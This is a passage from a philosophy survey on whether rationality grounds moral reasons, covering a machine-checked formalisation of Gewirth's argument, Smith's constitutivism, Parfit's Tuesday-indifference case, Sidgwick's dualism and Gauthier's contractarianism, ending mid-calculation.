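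A defender of Gewirth could answer that a person's need for freedom isn't just one standard among others, because she can't give up needing what all her actions depend on. This explains why Marcus can't ignore his own need, but Titus's need is inescapable in this way only for Titus. Korsgaard faced the same problem and tried to solve it by arguing that reasons are public. Gewirth claims to solve it by logic alone, without relying on any universal moral principle.

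### The computer-checked proof

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every inference in a proof and can find some proofs itself). They wanted to show that a computer could handle a complex moral theory without oversimplifying it, not to defend Gewirth's ethics.

Isabelle/HOL works in higher-order logic, which can generalise about properties and purposes as well as individuals. They built a second logic within it to suit Gewirth's subject. For obligations, they used a system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones with a conditional operator, "A ought to be the case, given B". This system can represent duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty, such as a duty to apologise for breaking a promise. Such duties lead to paradoxes in simpler systems.

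Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used David Kaplan's logic of context-dependent expressions to handle the word "I". Kaplan counts a sentence as valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, although the speaker might have been somewhere else. This notion of validity suits an argument that each agent is supposed to go through in the first person. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to adopt it to confirm Gewirth's claim that his conclusion holds necessarily.

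Automated tools also helped reveal gaps in the argument, which were filled with further premises. The table gives the main steps of the finished proof.

| Conclusion | What supports it |
|---|---|
| My purpose is good for me | Axiom: agents regard the purposes they act on as good |
| My freedom and well-being are good for me | Axioms: I need them for every purpose, and whatever I need for a good purpose is good |
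| I ought to have them | Added axiom: what an agent regards as necessarily good ought to be the case, if it is possible |
| It ought to be possible for me to have them | Added axiom: if something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible |
| Nobody ought to interfere with them | Added axiom: someone interferes with a thing if and only if it can't come about |
| I have a right to them | Definition: a right is an obligation on everyone not to interfere |
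| Every agent has this right | The proof works for any agent and any point of view |

The fourth step replaces Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" with "ought" implies "ought to be able to". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller consider this closer to what Gewirth wrote. They also assume that freedom and well-being are contingent, so that an agent can have or lack them, and that anyone who is an agent is an agent from every point of view.

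The program verified that the conclusion follows from the axioms, a check that takes under a second on an ordinary laptop. A companion program, Nitpick, showed that the axioms are consistent by finding a situation in which they are all true. That situation contains only one individual, so it can't show whether the axioms can all be true when two agents' needs conflict, as Marcus's and Titus's do.

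A valid proof guarantees only that the conclusion is true if the premises are. If all magpies can do algebra and Ben owns a magpie, then Ben's magpie can do algebra. A computer would confirm that inference even though the first premise is false. Gewirth's critics could always grant that his conclusion follows from strong enough premises, but anyone who accepts the logic and rejects the conclusion now has to say which axiom is false.

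Marcus would reject the axiom that turns a necessary good into an obligation. His life is a necessary good for him, but he may wonder why it follows that he ought to have it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this obligation as instrumental, like Elena's obligation to leave now if she wants to catch her train. But their operator expresses only that something ought to be the case, not for whom or by what standard. If it ought to be the case in this impersonal sense that Marcus lives, a duty on everyone not to kill him follows quickly. If it ought to be the case only by the standard of Marcus's needs, the later steps give Titus no reason to spare him. The proof therefore doesn't settle the dispute about line five, because the added axiom already assumes Gewirth's position.

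The axiom about interference is also stronger than it looks. If a rockfall traps a hiker so that she cannot enjoy freedom or well-being, the axiom implies that some individual is interfering with her.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller mention that Kornai proposed the principle in 2014 as a safety mechanism for artificial general intelligence. Kornai assumed that such a system could recognise itself and humans as agents, and would then have to respect human rights or contradict itself. An artificial agent that accepted all the axioms would contradict itself by denying the conclusion, but so would Ben if he accepted them. Kornai's proposal needs an agent that can't consistently give up the axiom about obligation, and the formal proof doesn't show that any such agent exists.

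The verified right also protects only against interference. Ben didn't put the stranger in the river, so it isn't obvious that he violates this right by leaving the rope on the bank. Gewirth believed that people have a duty to rescue others when doing so requires little sacrifice, but he needs a further argument for that duty.

### Smith's ideal agent

Smith's derivation includes a duty to help from the start. It replaces an argument that he made in *The Moral Problem* (1994) and now considers a failure. There he held that something is desirable only if all ideal reasoners would converge on wanting it, and he expected them to converge as their arguments improved. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each find grounds for rejecting the other's premises. To decide which of them was reasoning ideally, Smith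 would have to know which moral premises were credible. He couldn't assume an answer without arguing in a circle, because the convergence of ideal reasoners was supposed to show that there are moral facts.

Smith's newer argument starts from the nature of agency. Davis (2016) explains in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* that Smith groups "agent" with concepts like "toaster", "burglar" and "tennis player". Anyone who understands what these things are also understands what makes one better than another. We don't have to approve of burglary to recognise a good burglar. For Smith, an agent is something that forms beliefs about its world and acts on them to get what it wants. A good agent therefore has and exercises, to a high degree, the capacities to know its world and to realise its desires.

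These standards apply even to simple creatures. Smith, in *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a lecture from 2018, imagines a fish in surroundings that someone has rigged so that there seems to be food where there is none. The fish swims over and gets nothing, so its action fails on its own terms. From this modest beginning, Smith argues roughly as follows:

1. An ideal agent has and exercises both capacities as reliably as possible, whatever the world is like and whatever she happens to want.
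2. The capacities can conflict. If grass is green and she wants to believe that it is red, she must either fail to get what she wants or fail to know what colour grass is.
3. To avoid such conflicts, she must have a stronger desire, for its own sake, not to interfere with her capacity to know.
4. What she wants now could also damage her capacities later. So she must want to maintain her later capacities, and not to interfere with her use of them.
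5. She stands to other people much as she stands to her later self. So she must want to help everyone to have these capacities, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
6. What a person has reason to do depends on what an ideal version of that person would want her to do. So everyone has reason to help and not to interfere.

In the lecture, Smith thinks these reasons support a society that gives everyone basic education, health care and equality of opportunity, and otherwise leaves people to live as they please. The same reasons apply at the river, where the stranger is about to lose his capacities and Ben could save him.

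The desire in step three doesn't remove the conflict completely, because the agent still fails to get the belief about grass that she wanted. Smith answers that realising desires means giving priority to the stronger ones, so she has done what a good realiser of desires would do. She could also avoid the conflict by not wanting to believe falsehoods, but then her success would depend on what she happened to want, and Smith is looking for an agent whose success doesn't depend on luck.

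### Must a good agent preserve itself?

Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*, questions the fourth and fifth steps. The fourth assumes that an ideal agent has what she needs to stay ideal, as far as this is under her control. Bukoski points out that things with a function needn't be built to last, since a good missile destroys itself in performing its function. Unless Smith can explain why agents differ from missiles in this respect, he may have chosen a description of agency because it leads to moral conclusions.

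Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, tries to supply the explanation. A capacity must last until it has finished contributing to its function. Even a missile's guidance system has to keep working until the missile reaches its target. Some activities, such as telling a joke, have a point at which they are complete, while others, such as spending time with friends, can stop but are never complete. Lindeman argues that realising one's final desires is like spending time with friends in this respect, because people don't care for their families or look after their health in order to cross these things off a list. If agency never completes its function, an agent's capacities must always keep working.

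This distinguishes most people from missiles, but perhaps not everyone. An assassin might have only one final desire, to kill a particular man, and be willing to die doing it. Lindeman can say that the function of agency is to realise whatever desires an agent has, and that satisfying one desire doesn't complete that function. By that standard, the assassin would be a better agent if he took care to survive. But once his target is dead, he wants nothing that his capacities could get for him, so it is hard to see what he would lose, by his own standards, if he died.

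### From one's later self to everyone else

Even if an ideal agent must protect her later capacities, she might care only about her own. Smith gives several arguments for extending her concern to other people's. The agent relies on other people, who can help or interfere with her much as her past self could. Davis reports that Smith also thinks it would be arbitrary for the agent to distinguish between relying on herself and relying on others. Smith further argues that the agent's reasons for protecting her later capacities would remain even if she changed so much that the later person was no longer her.

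Bukoski replies that my later self obviously differs from a stranger, because my later self is me, or is at least psychologically continuous with me. Smith needs to explain why this difference is irrelevant. Otherwise, Bukoski thinks, the claim that it is irrelevant is either unmotivated or begs the question. An egoist would certainly agree, because egoists think this difference matters more than any other.

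Lindeman thinks a narrower claim is enough for Smith's argument. An agent can damage her later capacities directly, by neglecting them now, or indirectly, by hindering or failing to help someone she will later depend on. She can't know in advance who that will be, so an agent who wants to help only those she expects to need is less secure than one who wants to help everybody. Lindeman answers the objection that an agent is overwhelmingly unlikely to depend on most people by saying that an ideal agent must have whatever she might need, however unlikely she is to need it.

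But a stranger whom the agent helps today might also use his capacities to attack her tomorrow. If even a remote chance of needing him gives her a reason to help him, a remote chance of having to fight him seems to give her a reason to disable him. Lindeman raises this difficulty in a note and says that Smith must explain why an agent doesn't undermine herself by helping someone who later hinders her. Lindeman suggests that the phrase about doing what is possible may cover such cases. Without a better answer, the argument doesn't support helping strangers any more than it supports treating them as threats.

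Smith's 2018 lecture argues from agents' dependence on others in a different way. However capable an agent is, her capacities remain fragile if the people around her might attack her. Her capacities are safer if those people are ideal and want to help her, and safer still if they would recognise a reason to help her even when they didn't want to. Smith concludes that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, and that all of them want to help one another and not interfere.

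This shows why an agent benefits from her neighbours' good will, but not why she must have good will herself. Caligula would be safest if everyone around him wanted to help him and he was free to do as he liked. Smith can reply that all agents share one standard, so whatever makes Caligula's neighbours ideal agents is also required of him. But their good will protects Caligula's capacities, and it remains unclear why it makes them better agents. A tree grows more reliably if the trees around it don't block its light, but it doesn't follow that a good tree leaves light for its neighbours.

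### Why the ideal should matter to anyone else

Even if ideal agents want to help everyone, Bukoski asks, what does this have to do with the reasons of people who are not ideal? He thinks Smith uses "ideal agent" in two senses. In the newer argument, it means an excellent example of the kind "agent". In Smith's earlier theory of reasons, it means a fully rational version of oneself, whose desires determine what one has reason to do. This fully rational self may not share the excellent agent's desires.

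Lindeman replies that a fully rational adviser has to form true beliefs about what is desirable, and not just by luck. An adviser with no desire to protect her own thinking might undermine it for the sake of something else she wanted. So she needs any desire that secures the capacities she uses in deliberation. This is a good answer for the adviser's own capacities. To extend it to a desire to help strangers, Lindeman needs the argument about indirect dependence, which runs into the problem of strangers who turn out to be enemies.

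In a manuscript that Lindeman discusses, Enoch applies his earlier objection to Smith, asking why we should care about the function of agency. Ferrero makes the related point in *Constitutivism, Moral* that judging a knife to be a good one doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to do anything with it.

Lindeman answers Enoch that Smith needs only to show that the function of agency explains reasons everyone has, not to make anybody care. Smith's theory of reasons connects the two. Enoch expects this answer to disappoint anyone who felt the force of the question, because it amounts to saying that this is what "reason" means. Lindeman doesn't see why the answer would be merely linguistic. Smith is better placed here than constitutivists who have no separate theory of reasons, but he has to defend that theory too. Ben may grant that an ideal version of himself would throw the rope, and still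 wonder why that version's desires should determine his reasons when he lacks its concern for strangers. Lindeman herself is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds.

### Smith's 2024 statement

In his 2024 paper, Smith compares theories of reasons by how reliably an ideal agent would do what she has most reason to do under each theory. He also prefers the theory that assumes less, provided it explains at least as much.

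Smith first improves the Humean theory by adding self-control. A Humean ideal agent might be disposed to pinch himself whenever he is about to act irrationally, so that the pain makes him do what he has most reason to do. But what he wants today could still conflict with what he wants tomorrow, and other people could still get in his way. A Humean can suppose that all these desires happen to harmonise, but if they didn't, nobody would be open to criticism for it, so there would be no failing to correct.

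On Smith's own theory, people can be criticised for lacking the desires to help and not to interfere. If an ideal agent's neighbours lost these desires, they would still know they had reason to leave him alone, and they could use self-control to do so. The agent would therefore be more secure than his Humean counterpart. Smith thinks this should persuade even Humeans, because his theory is as compatible with a scientific view of the world as theirs.

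Humeans have grounds to resist Smith's argument. Marcus would be safer if Titus had a reason to spare him and knew it, but this only gives Marcus a motive to wish that Smith's theory were true. It isn't evidence that the theory is true. Reliability alone is also a poor test of a theory of reasons. If the only thing anyone had reason to do was keep breathing, ideal agents would very reliably do what they had reason to do. Smith can reject that theory because it explains too little, but then his case depends on what a theory of reasons has to explain. If it has to explain why everyone has a reason not to torture, Street and other Humeans will deny that everyone has such a reason.

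Smith acknowledges that he has argued only that his theory is better than the Humean one, and he leaves the argument that it is the best available for another occasion. He also accepts that it gives people three vague reasons (to help, not to interfere, and otherwise to do whatever they want) and little guidance about how to weigh them against each other. He would make these reasons more precise partly by getting people to agree on social rules and partly by further reflection, which should start from the three reasons and not from people's existing moral convictions.

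Davis shows that the first two reasons can often conflict. If a woman is about to take a drug that will impair her mind, stopping her would interfere with what she wants now, but leaving her alone would fail to protect the capacities she will need later. Davis argues that Smith's theory should include a presumption against interfering, and perhaps an absolute requirement not to. That would fit the common belief that adults may take risks with their own minds.

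The theory fits other moral beliefs less well. Davis points out that the duties concern having and using capacities, not well-being. Smith now counts kangaroos and magpies as agents, though they have no normative reasons of their own, so the beaten dog is presumably an agent too. Beating it would then be wrong because it stops the dog from getting what it wants, whereas Ana thinks it is wrong because it hurts the dog.

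## Rationality as responding to reasons

Ana says Ben shouldn't beat the dog because it hurts the dog. Reasons theorists think she needs no deeper explanation. They hold that some facts count for or against an act whatever the agent wants, and that a rational mind responds to such facts when its evidence makes them available. On this view an end can itself be mistaken, as Ben's is if he beats the dog in order to cause it pain. A critic can say so without finding a conflict among Ben's preferences or deriving a duty from the nature of agency.

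Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, divides theories of practical reasons into two groups. Desire-based theories, such as the Humean view, trace all practical reasons to what people want, or would want after informed deliberation. Value-based theories trace them to facts about what is worth achieving. On both kinds of theory, people usually have some reason to fulfil their desires, because most of what they want is in some way worth achieving. Suppose Hana wants to learn the piano. On a desire-based theory, this gives her a reason to practise. On Parfit's value-based theory, her reason is whatever makes playing worthwhile, such as the pleasure of it, and this is also a reason for her to want to play. Her desire itself provides no reason, but it can affect the facts that do, for example if wanting to play would make her miserable without lessons. On most desire-based theories, the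 strength of her reason depends on how strongly she wants to play, while on Parfit's it depends on how worthwhile playing would be. Since people often prefer what is less worth achieving, the two kinds of theory often differ on what someone has most reason to do.

The theories disagree most about ends. Parfit thinks that the most important practical reasons are reasons for having desires, and that desire-based theories can't recognise them. He has no definition of a reason that would persuade a doubter, and he admits that "counts in favour of" just means "is a reason for". So he relies on examples, and the best ones concern a person's own pain.

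### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a man who cares about his future experiences in the usual way, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures that will come on a future Tuesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when one arrives, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would. Parfit (1995) said in an interview that the man would choose great agony on a coming Tuesday over mild pain on the Monday or Wednesday.

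Parfit thinks the man has a reason not to prefer the agony, since it is much worse, and that its falling on a Tuesday gives him no reason to prefer it. In a blog post, *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), the philosopher Richard Chappell calls the preference irrational because it discriminates arbitrarily. Neither criticism relies on anything else the man wants.

His preferences needn't violate the axioms of decision theory, provided that agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday count as different outcomes. But Broome's remedy for Maurice would rule them out if the day of the week can't justify a preference. The man would then have to be indifferent between agony on Tuesday and agony on Wednesday. Yet he prefers agony on Tuesday to mild pain on Wednesday, and mild pain on Wednesday to agony on Wednesday, so by transitivity he should prefer Tuesday's agony to Wednesday's. He can't meet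 both demands. A man who preferred agony to mild pain on every day of the week could meet both. To criticize him, one has to say that agony is worth avoiding.

A milder form of this attitude is common. Parfit (1984) describes deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes, because a moment's agony seems better than easing it off hair by hair. When the time comes, he changes his mind. In the interview, he argues that a postponed ordeal is just as painful and still one's own, so delay is no reason to accept a worse one.

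Timing may matter in other ways. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that the common notion of pursuing pleasure rationally includes equal concern for all parts of one's conscious life. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, replies that this conflicts with robust preferences most people have. In one of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or is about to have a one-hour operation today. Most people would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over. If that hope is rational, a critic can't condemn every preference about the timing of pain, and must also judge which ones are arbitrary. Tuesday-indifference is an easy case because nobody can think of a reason for it.

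### The agony argument

Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) turns such cases against desire-based theories, which he calls subjectivist. Sobel, in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, replies on the subjectivists' behalf. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. If reasons came only from desires, someone with no present desire that avoiding it would serve would have no such reason.
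3. So reasons don't come only from desires.

Sobel thinks this is a stronger objection than the usual one about moral reasons. Many subjectivists are willing to accept that a person like Caligula has no reason to be moral, but it is harder to accept that someone who will be in agony tomorrow has no reason to pick up a painkiller today.

Sobel accepts the first premise and disputes the second. For Parfit, a sensation is agony only if the person having it strongly dislikes it, and nobody has reasons to like or dislike a sensation. But once a person dislikes one, he has a reason to avoid it. Parfit therefore has to distinguish disliking from desiring, or the reason would come from a desire. He points out that people can want things about the future but can dislike only what they are feeling now, and that desires, unlike dislikes, can be fulfilled. Sobel replies that this distinguishes disliking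 a sensation from wanting not to be in pain, but there are many other kinds of desire. Disliking a present sensation may even be the kind of desire that subjectivists should trust most, because nobody knows what the sensation is like better than the person feeling it.

This explains the reasons a person has while he is in agony. To explain the reasons he has beforehand, Sobel adds a transfer principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. Sobel compares this principle to the means-end principle, which directs people's concerns towards useful acts without giving them new concerns.

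In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2020) imagines a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff. He knows that a fall could disable him for life, and he sincerely doesn't care. Subjectivists who count only present desires say he has no reason to be careful unless being careful serves something he wants now, but on Sobel's principle he does have a reason.

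Shemmer is a subjectivist himself but rejects the principle that future reasons always give people present ones. Sobel defends it by saying that people who follow it serve their own concerns, but this defence assumes that future concerns already count. The principle also has odd results. Suppose a woman who loves books knows that she will one day care only about money. The principle gives her a reason to start preparing for that life now, though she sees nothing attractive in it. Shemmer thinks future reasons only sometimes give people present ones, and he doesn't make an exception for agony.

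Sobel could restrict the principle to reasons involving pleasure and pain, where its results are most plausible. But he would have to explain why only those reasons transfer. The obvious explanation is that agony is worth avoiding no matter what a person wants now, which a subjectivist can't accept.

Even if the principle works, it helps Humeans only with prudence. They can use it to criticise the man who schedules his agony for a Tuesday, because he will dislike the agony himself, but they can't use it to criticise Ben, because the stranger's dislike of drowning will never be his.

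### Street's defence of the eccentric

Sharon Street denies the first premise. Her Humean constructivism implies that a person with coherent values has no reason to care about Tuesdays if nothing in those values supports caring. In her 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she imagines such a person in detail to make this implication easier to accept. Chappell's reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes the two interpretations of Parfit's example that Street distinguishes.

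On one interpretation, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday, he schedules an agonising operation for the next day to avoid a lesser pain later in the week. On Tuesday, he is horrified and tries to cancel it. This fits Parfit's remark that the man cares in the normal way while a Tuesday lasts. But then it is almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week, and his decision on Monday may disturb us because it imposes suffering on a person who objects. That would be a moral complaint, whereas Parfit wanted an example of irrationality.

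On the other interpretation, the man never cares about pain that falls on a Tuesday, whether before, during or after it. Street calls him Indy and suggests that some bizarre evolutionary history gave him regular periods of detachment, which happen to coincide with Tuesdays. He feels the pain but stays calm, like a Buddhist monk distancing himself from the heat of burning coals. It seems quite sensible for Indy to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

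Chappell agrees, but thinks this is because Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences follow a difference in how pain affects him, and most people would also rather have their pains when they wouldn't suffer from them. Chappell proposes a third interpretation, in which the man's psychology is the same every day and his preference is about Tuesdays as such. If he mistakenly thinks it is Wednesday, pain feels as bad to him as it ever does.

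To distinguish this man from Indy, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions on an experience machine, which can produce any experience. The Tuesday session would cause intense suffering and make the user believe it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself from the pain. The Wednesday session would cause only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane but cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent to it, but he no longer looks reasonable.

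This restores Parfit's example, which needs the pain to be equally bad on every day. It doesn't refute Street's theory, because Chappell's last step is an intuition that choosing Tuesday is irrational. Street can reply that a coherent man who chooses Tuesday has no reason to choose otherwise. But she loses the support of Indy's calm, which had made her conclusion seem harmless.

### Sidgwick and the step from prudence to morality

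Ben can accept everything Parfit says about a person's own future agony and still leave the rope on the bank. To criticise Ben, a reasons theorist must also show that other people's suffering gives him reasons.

Sidgwick tried to take this step in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). A prudent woman forms an idea of her good as a whole by comparing what is good for her at different times. Sidgwick thought she could form an idea of universal good in the same way, by comparing what is good for different people. From the point of view of the universe, as he put it, no individual's good matters more than any other's. He thought it self-evident that a rational being should aim at good in general and not just at her own share of it. By this axiom of rational benevolence, saving the stranger's life matters far more than the trouble of throwing a rope.

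But Sidgwick also saw how an egoist could resist. If the egoist claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he has to admit that someone else's equal happiness is just as good. He can avoid this by claiming only that his happiness is the rational end for him. He can also point out that the difference between two people matters more than the difference between two days, because he will be there to suffer on both Tuesday and Wednesday but will never suffer the stranger's pain.

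Sidgwick couldn't show that the egoist was irrational, and he found egoism and benevolence equally compelling. de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, recount that he ended his book in despair over the apparent conflict between the two, which he called the dualism of practical reason.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer try to resolve the conflict between egoism and benevolence by using Street's argument against moral realism. Street argues that natural selection favoured values that helped people to survive and reproduce. If moral truths are independent of anyone's values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that evolution favoured were also the true ones. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this undermines many intuitions, including the appeal of egoism. Creatures who look after themselves tend to survive, so people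 would find egoism compelling whether or not it was true. The two philosophers argue that Street's argument doesn't undermine benevolence, because equal concern for strangers who can give nothing in return has no comparable advantage, and people reach it by using a general capacity to reason, much as they reach the truths of higher mathematics.

The asymmetry may not be so clear. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that rational benevolence is open to debunking, just as prudence is. For example, people might have evolved sympathy for relatives and allies, then found it natural to extend that sympathy to everyone.

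The belief that suffering is bad also has an obvious evolutionary explanation. If that explanation undermines the belief, impartial people lose their reason to prevent suffering. A utilitarian might answer that anyone who has been in pain knows directly that it is bad. But an egoist can also appeal to experience and say that the only pain he directly knows to be bad is his own. Even if the evolutionary argument works, it removes a reason to believe egoism without showing that egoism is false.

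Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, finds another weakness in egoism's assumptions about personal identity. An egoist treats the line between himself and others as fundamental. If a person's connection to his later self is a matter of degree, as Parfit believed, that line is less sharp than egoism needs it to be. However, a weaker connection to his later self could also lead someone to care less about that self without caring more about strangers.

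Parfit kept part of Sidgwick's dualism. In *On What Matters*, he holds that an agent often has sufficient reason to do either of two acts when one would be impartially best and the other would be better for the agent or people close to him. A mother who spends her savings on her daughter's education, when the money could have done more good abroad, is not necessarily irrational. This view probably doesn't help Ben, because he can save a man's life while giving up almost nothing, and the satisfaction of seeing the man drown is a poor reason to let it happen.

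### Is ignoring moral reasons irrational?

Parfit and T. M. Scanlon both believe in reasons that everyone has, such as a reason to help the stranger, but they use the word "irrational" more sparingly than one might expect of realists considering a case like Ben's.

Parfit holds that facts provide reasons, while the rationality of a desire or an act depends on the person's beliefs. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to jump. A patient who thinks a treatment is dangerous and has no benefit would be irrational to take it, even if it would save her life. So people who do wrong because they are mistaken about the facts need not be irrational.

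Parfit says that when people know the relevant facts, the most rational thing for them to do is what they have most reason to do. Ben isn't mistaken about the facts, so if he has most reason to throw the rope, walking away is less than fully rational. Whether to call it "irrational" is a further question, since people usually keep that word for serious failings.

Scanlon's definition is narrower. In his 1998 book, he calls people irrational only when they recognise something as a reason but aren't affected by it in the appropriate way. A smoker who judges that she has conclusive reason to stop, but doesn't form the intention, is irrational in this sense. Ben doesn't regard the stranger's life as a reason to do anything, so his attitudes don't conflict with his own judgement. Scanlon could call him insensitive and badly wrong about his reasons without calling him irrational. By this definition,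 even a man who sincerely sees no reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays is mistaken but not irrational, though Parfit would call his preference irrational.

A philosopher can be a realist about moral reasons and still deny that immoral people are always irrational. In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip argues that gross immorality is substantively irrational but need not be structurally irrational. He calls an act grossly immoral when the moral reasons against it outweigh everything in its favour. He exempts people who aren't to blame for their moral ignorance, such as those whose evidence about morality is misleading, but not people who are simply insensitive to what matters morally. If he exempted them too, the theory would condemn people only for failing to live up to their own standards.

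Worsnip uses the distinction between being coherent and responding to reasons to answer Philippa Foot's 1972 argument that morality need not give everyone reasons. Foot observed that a man who rejects morality "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Because he doesn't defeat his own purposes, she thought he need not be irrational, and inferred that he may have no reason to be moral. If "irrational" means incoherent, the inference fails, because someone can be coherent while ignoring his reasons. If it means unresponsive to reasons, Foot hasn't shown that the villain is rational, since he may be pursuing his purposes efficiently while ignoring reasons to give them up.

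That is a good answer to Foot, but it only rebuts an argument against moral reasons. Worsnip doesn't claim to defend them comprehensively, and a Humean who accepts his answer can still say that Ben has no moral reasons.

### Available reasons or coherence

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord define rationality as responding correctly to one's available reasons, while John Broome limits it to coherence. In Fogal and Worsnip's reconstruction, Broome starts from the fact that people aren't irrational for ignoring reasons they don't know about, and infers that a rational person must respond to reasons through her beliefs. He thinks the best version of this idea is that she intends to do whatever she believes her reasons require. But this is a requirement that her beliefs and intentions cohere, so it belongs with other coherence requirements, such as avoiding contradictions and taking the means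 to one's ends. Broome therefore sees no need for a further kind of rationality.

Broome also argues that how rational a person is depends only on her mind. Suppose Lois, whose fish is contaminated, has a twin who has the same thoughts and experiences but whose fish is clean. The two women are equally rational, although only Lois has a decisive reason not to eat. So rationality can't consist in responding to reasons of that kind. Kiesewetter and Lord can accept this, because the salmonella isn't among Lois's available reasons, and if the twins have the same evidence, they have the same available reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore finds it unclear whether Broome's argument counts against their definition.

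We can test whether the dispute is verbal by dropping the word "rational" and seeing what the two sides still disagree about. The man in the garage drinks petrol because he believes, despite the smell, that it is gin. Kiesewetter and Lord call him irrational. Broome need not, if the man's attitudes fit together, but he can agree that the man is ignoring excellent evidence and shouldn't drink. Here the disagreement does seem to be about a word. The same is true of Ben, if both sides grant that he is coherent and has decisive reason to throw the rope.

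Even if the two kinds of rationality had different names, Kiesewetter and Lord would still disagree with Broome about why incoherence is a fault. They think it is a symptom of failing to respond to reasons, while Broome thinks it can be a fault even when a person's reasons permit each of her attitudes.

Ralph Wedgwood argues that the two definitions ultimately describe the same thing. If a person's evidence consists of her own mental states, responding to it is a way of making those states fit together. Fogal and Worsnip think this makes the idea of coherence too broad. A baseball fan might honestly overestimate her evidence that the Orioles will win today. Her belief would go beyond her evidence, but from her point of view, none of her mental states would conflict. Ben's mind may also be free of conflict, since he knows that the stranger will die but doesn't see this as a reason to act.

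On Kiesewetter and Lord's definition, whether Ben is rational depends on what makes a reason available to him. If he only needs to know the fact that provides the reason, the stranger's danger is available to him, because he can see the man drowning. If he also needs evidence that the danger counts in favour of helping, a critic has to say what that evidence is and whether Ben has it.

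## Agreement among rational agents with different values

A reasons theorist has to show that Ben overlooks a reason to throw the rope. Contractarians instead start from what each person already wants and ask which rules everyone would accept. Ana and Ben can disagree about what is worth wanting, as long as each can accept the same rules for the sake of their own ends.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of this approach. Contractualists, such as John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, follow Kant in holding that rationality requires us to respect persons, so we must be able to justify moral principles to each person. Ben can reject that starting point, just as he rejected Korsgaard's claim that other people's humanity gives him reasons. Contractarians, such as David Gauthier, follow Thomas Hobbes and assume only that people pursue their own interests. Their starting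 point is harder for Ben to reject because it doesn't require him to care about anything new.

### Hobbes's Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argues that people without a government live in fear of one another and have good reason to agree to peace. But an agreement is of little use unless people keep it. In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he writes that justice consists in keeping valid covenants, and that covenants become valid only when a civil power is strong enough to compel people to keep them. He then introduces the Foole, who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice.

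The Foole admits that people make covenants and call breaking them unjust. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) quotes him asking whether breaking a covenant might sometimes be consistent with the kind of reason that "dictates to every man his own good". So he keeps his agreements only when doing so benefits him.

Hobbes gives the Foole two answers. The first is that nobody can rely on a man who thinks like this, so other people will let him join them only by mistake. The second is that a powerful sovereign can punish anyone who breaks a covenant, though fear of punishment gives the Foole a reason to keep his word only when he might get caught. Gauthier wanted what Uzan-Milofsky calls a moral answer rather than a political one. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he develops Hobbes's first answer, arguing that rational people would keep fair agreements without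 a sovereign to enforce them.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Suppose that Iris and Paul agree to swap a bag of coffee for a jar of honey by post. They will never deal with each other again, and either of them could send an empty box. Each has the following utilities:

- 1 for sending an empty box and receiving a full one
- u″ if both boxes are full
- u′ if both boxes are empty
- 0 for sending a full box and receiving an empty one

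Here 0 < u′ < u″ < 1. Whatever Paul does, Iris does better by sending an empty box, and the same is true of Paul. If they both reason this way, they each get u′, although they could each have had u″. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Gauthier's terms, a straightforward maximiser breaks an agreement whenever she would gain by doing so. A constrained maximiser may have the same ends, but she keeps a fair agreement when she expects her partner to keep it, even if she could gain by cheating. If she expects her partner to cheat, she cheats too. She benefits because other constrained maximisers will cooperate with her, but not with anyone they recognise as a cheat.

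An early version of Gauthier's argument assumed that people can always tell which kind of person they are dealing with. Uzan-Milofsky recounts that Gauthier revised it after Derek Parfit pointed out this assumption. The later version assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can identify their dispositions fairly accurately but not with certainty.

Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one. In all other meetings, both boxes are empty. The table gives the average result of each kind of meeting.

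| Partner | Constrained maximiser gets | Straightforward maximiser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained (chance r) | pu″ + (1 − p)u′ | q + (1 − q)u′ |
| Straightforward (chance 1 − r) | (1 − q)u′ | u′ |

Weighting each row by its chance gives the expected utility of each disposition:

- Constrained: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′
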